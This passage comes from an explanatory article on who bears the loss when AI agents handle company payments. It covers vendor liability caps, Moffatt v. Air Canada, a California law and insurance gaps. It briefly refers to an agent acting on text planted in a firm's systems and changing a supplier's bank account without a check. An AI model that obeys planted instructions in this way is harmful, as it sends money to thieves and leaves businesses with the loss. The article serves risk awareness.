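Companies that sell models and agents typically make the customer responsible for the outputs and cap their own liability, often at the previous year's fees. If the manufacturer pays $6,000 a year in fees and loses $40,000, it could recover at most $6,000 under such a cap, even if it proved that the model caused the loss. Some payment companies offer more protection. American Express launched purchase protection for agents in April 2026, according to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. This does little for a company that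 pays invoices by bank transfer.

An early ruling went against a firm that blamed its software, as firms that use agents would often like to do. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

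In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Nobody had manipulated the chatbot, but an honest customer who is wrongly refused a refund because of text planted in a firm's systems has no more control over that text than Moffatt had over the chatbot's mistakes.

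Similarly, a California law in force since January 2026 prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly at fault.

Fault also matters between the manufacturer and Harlow, because paying a thief doesn't automatically settle the bill. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a hacker used a car dealer's email account to redirect about $736,000 that another dealer owed it. A US appeals court sent the case back for the lower court to decide which dealer had been better placed to prevent the fraud, and to divide the loss if both were at fault. If someone had hijacked Harlow's mailbox, the manufacturer could make the same argument. Its case would be stronger with a record of the phone call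 it made before changing the account, and weaker with a log of the agent changing the account unchecked.

Insurance may not cover the loss. Policies against this kind of fraud often cover an employee who acts on a false instruction but, like the UK definition of a deceived consumer, may not apply to an AI agent. The manufacturer should ask its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy also covers an agent acting on a false instruction.
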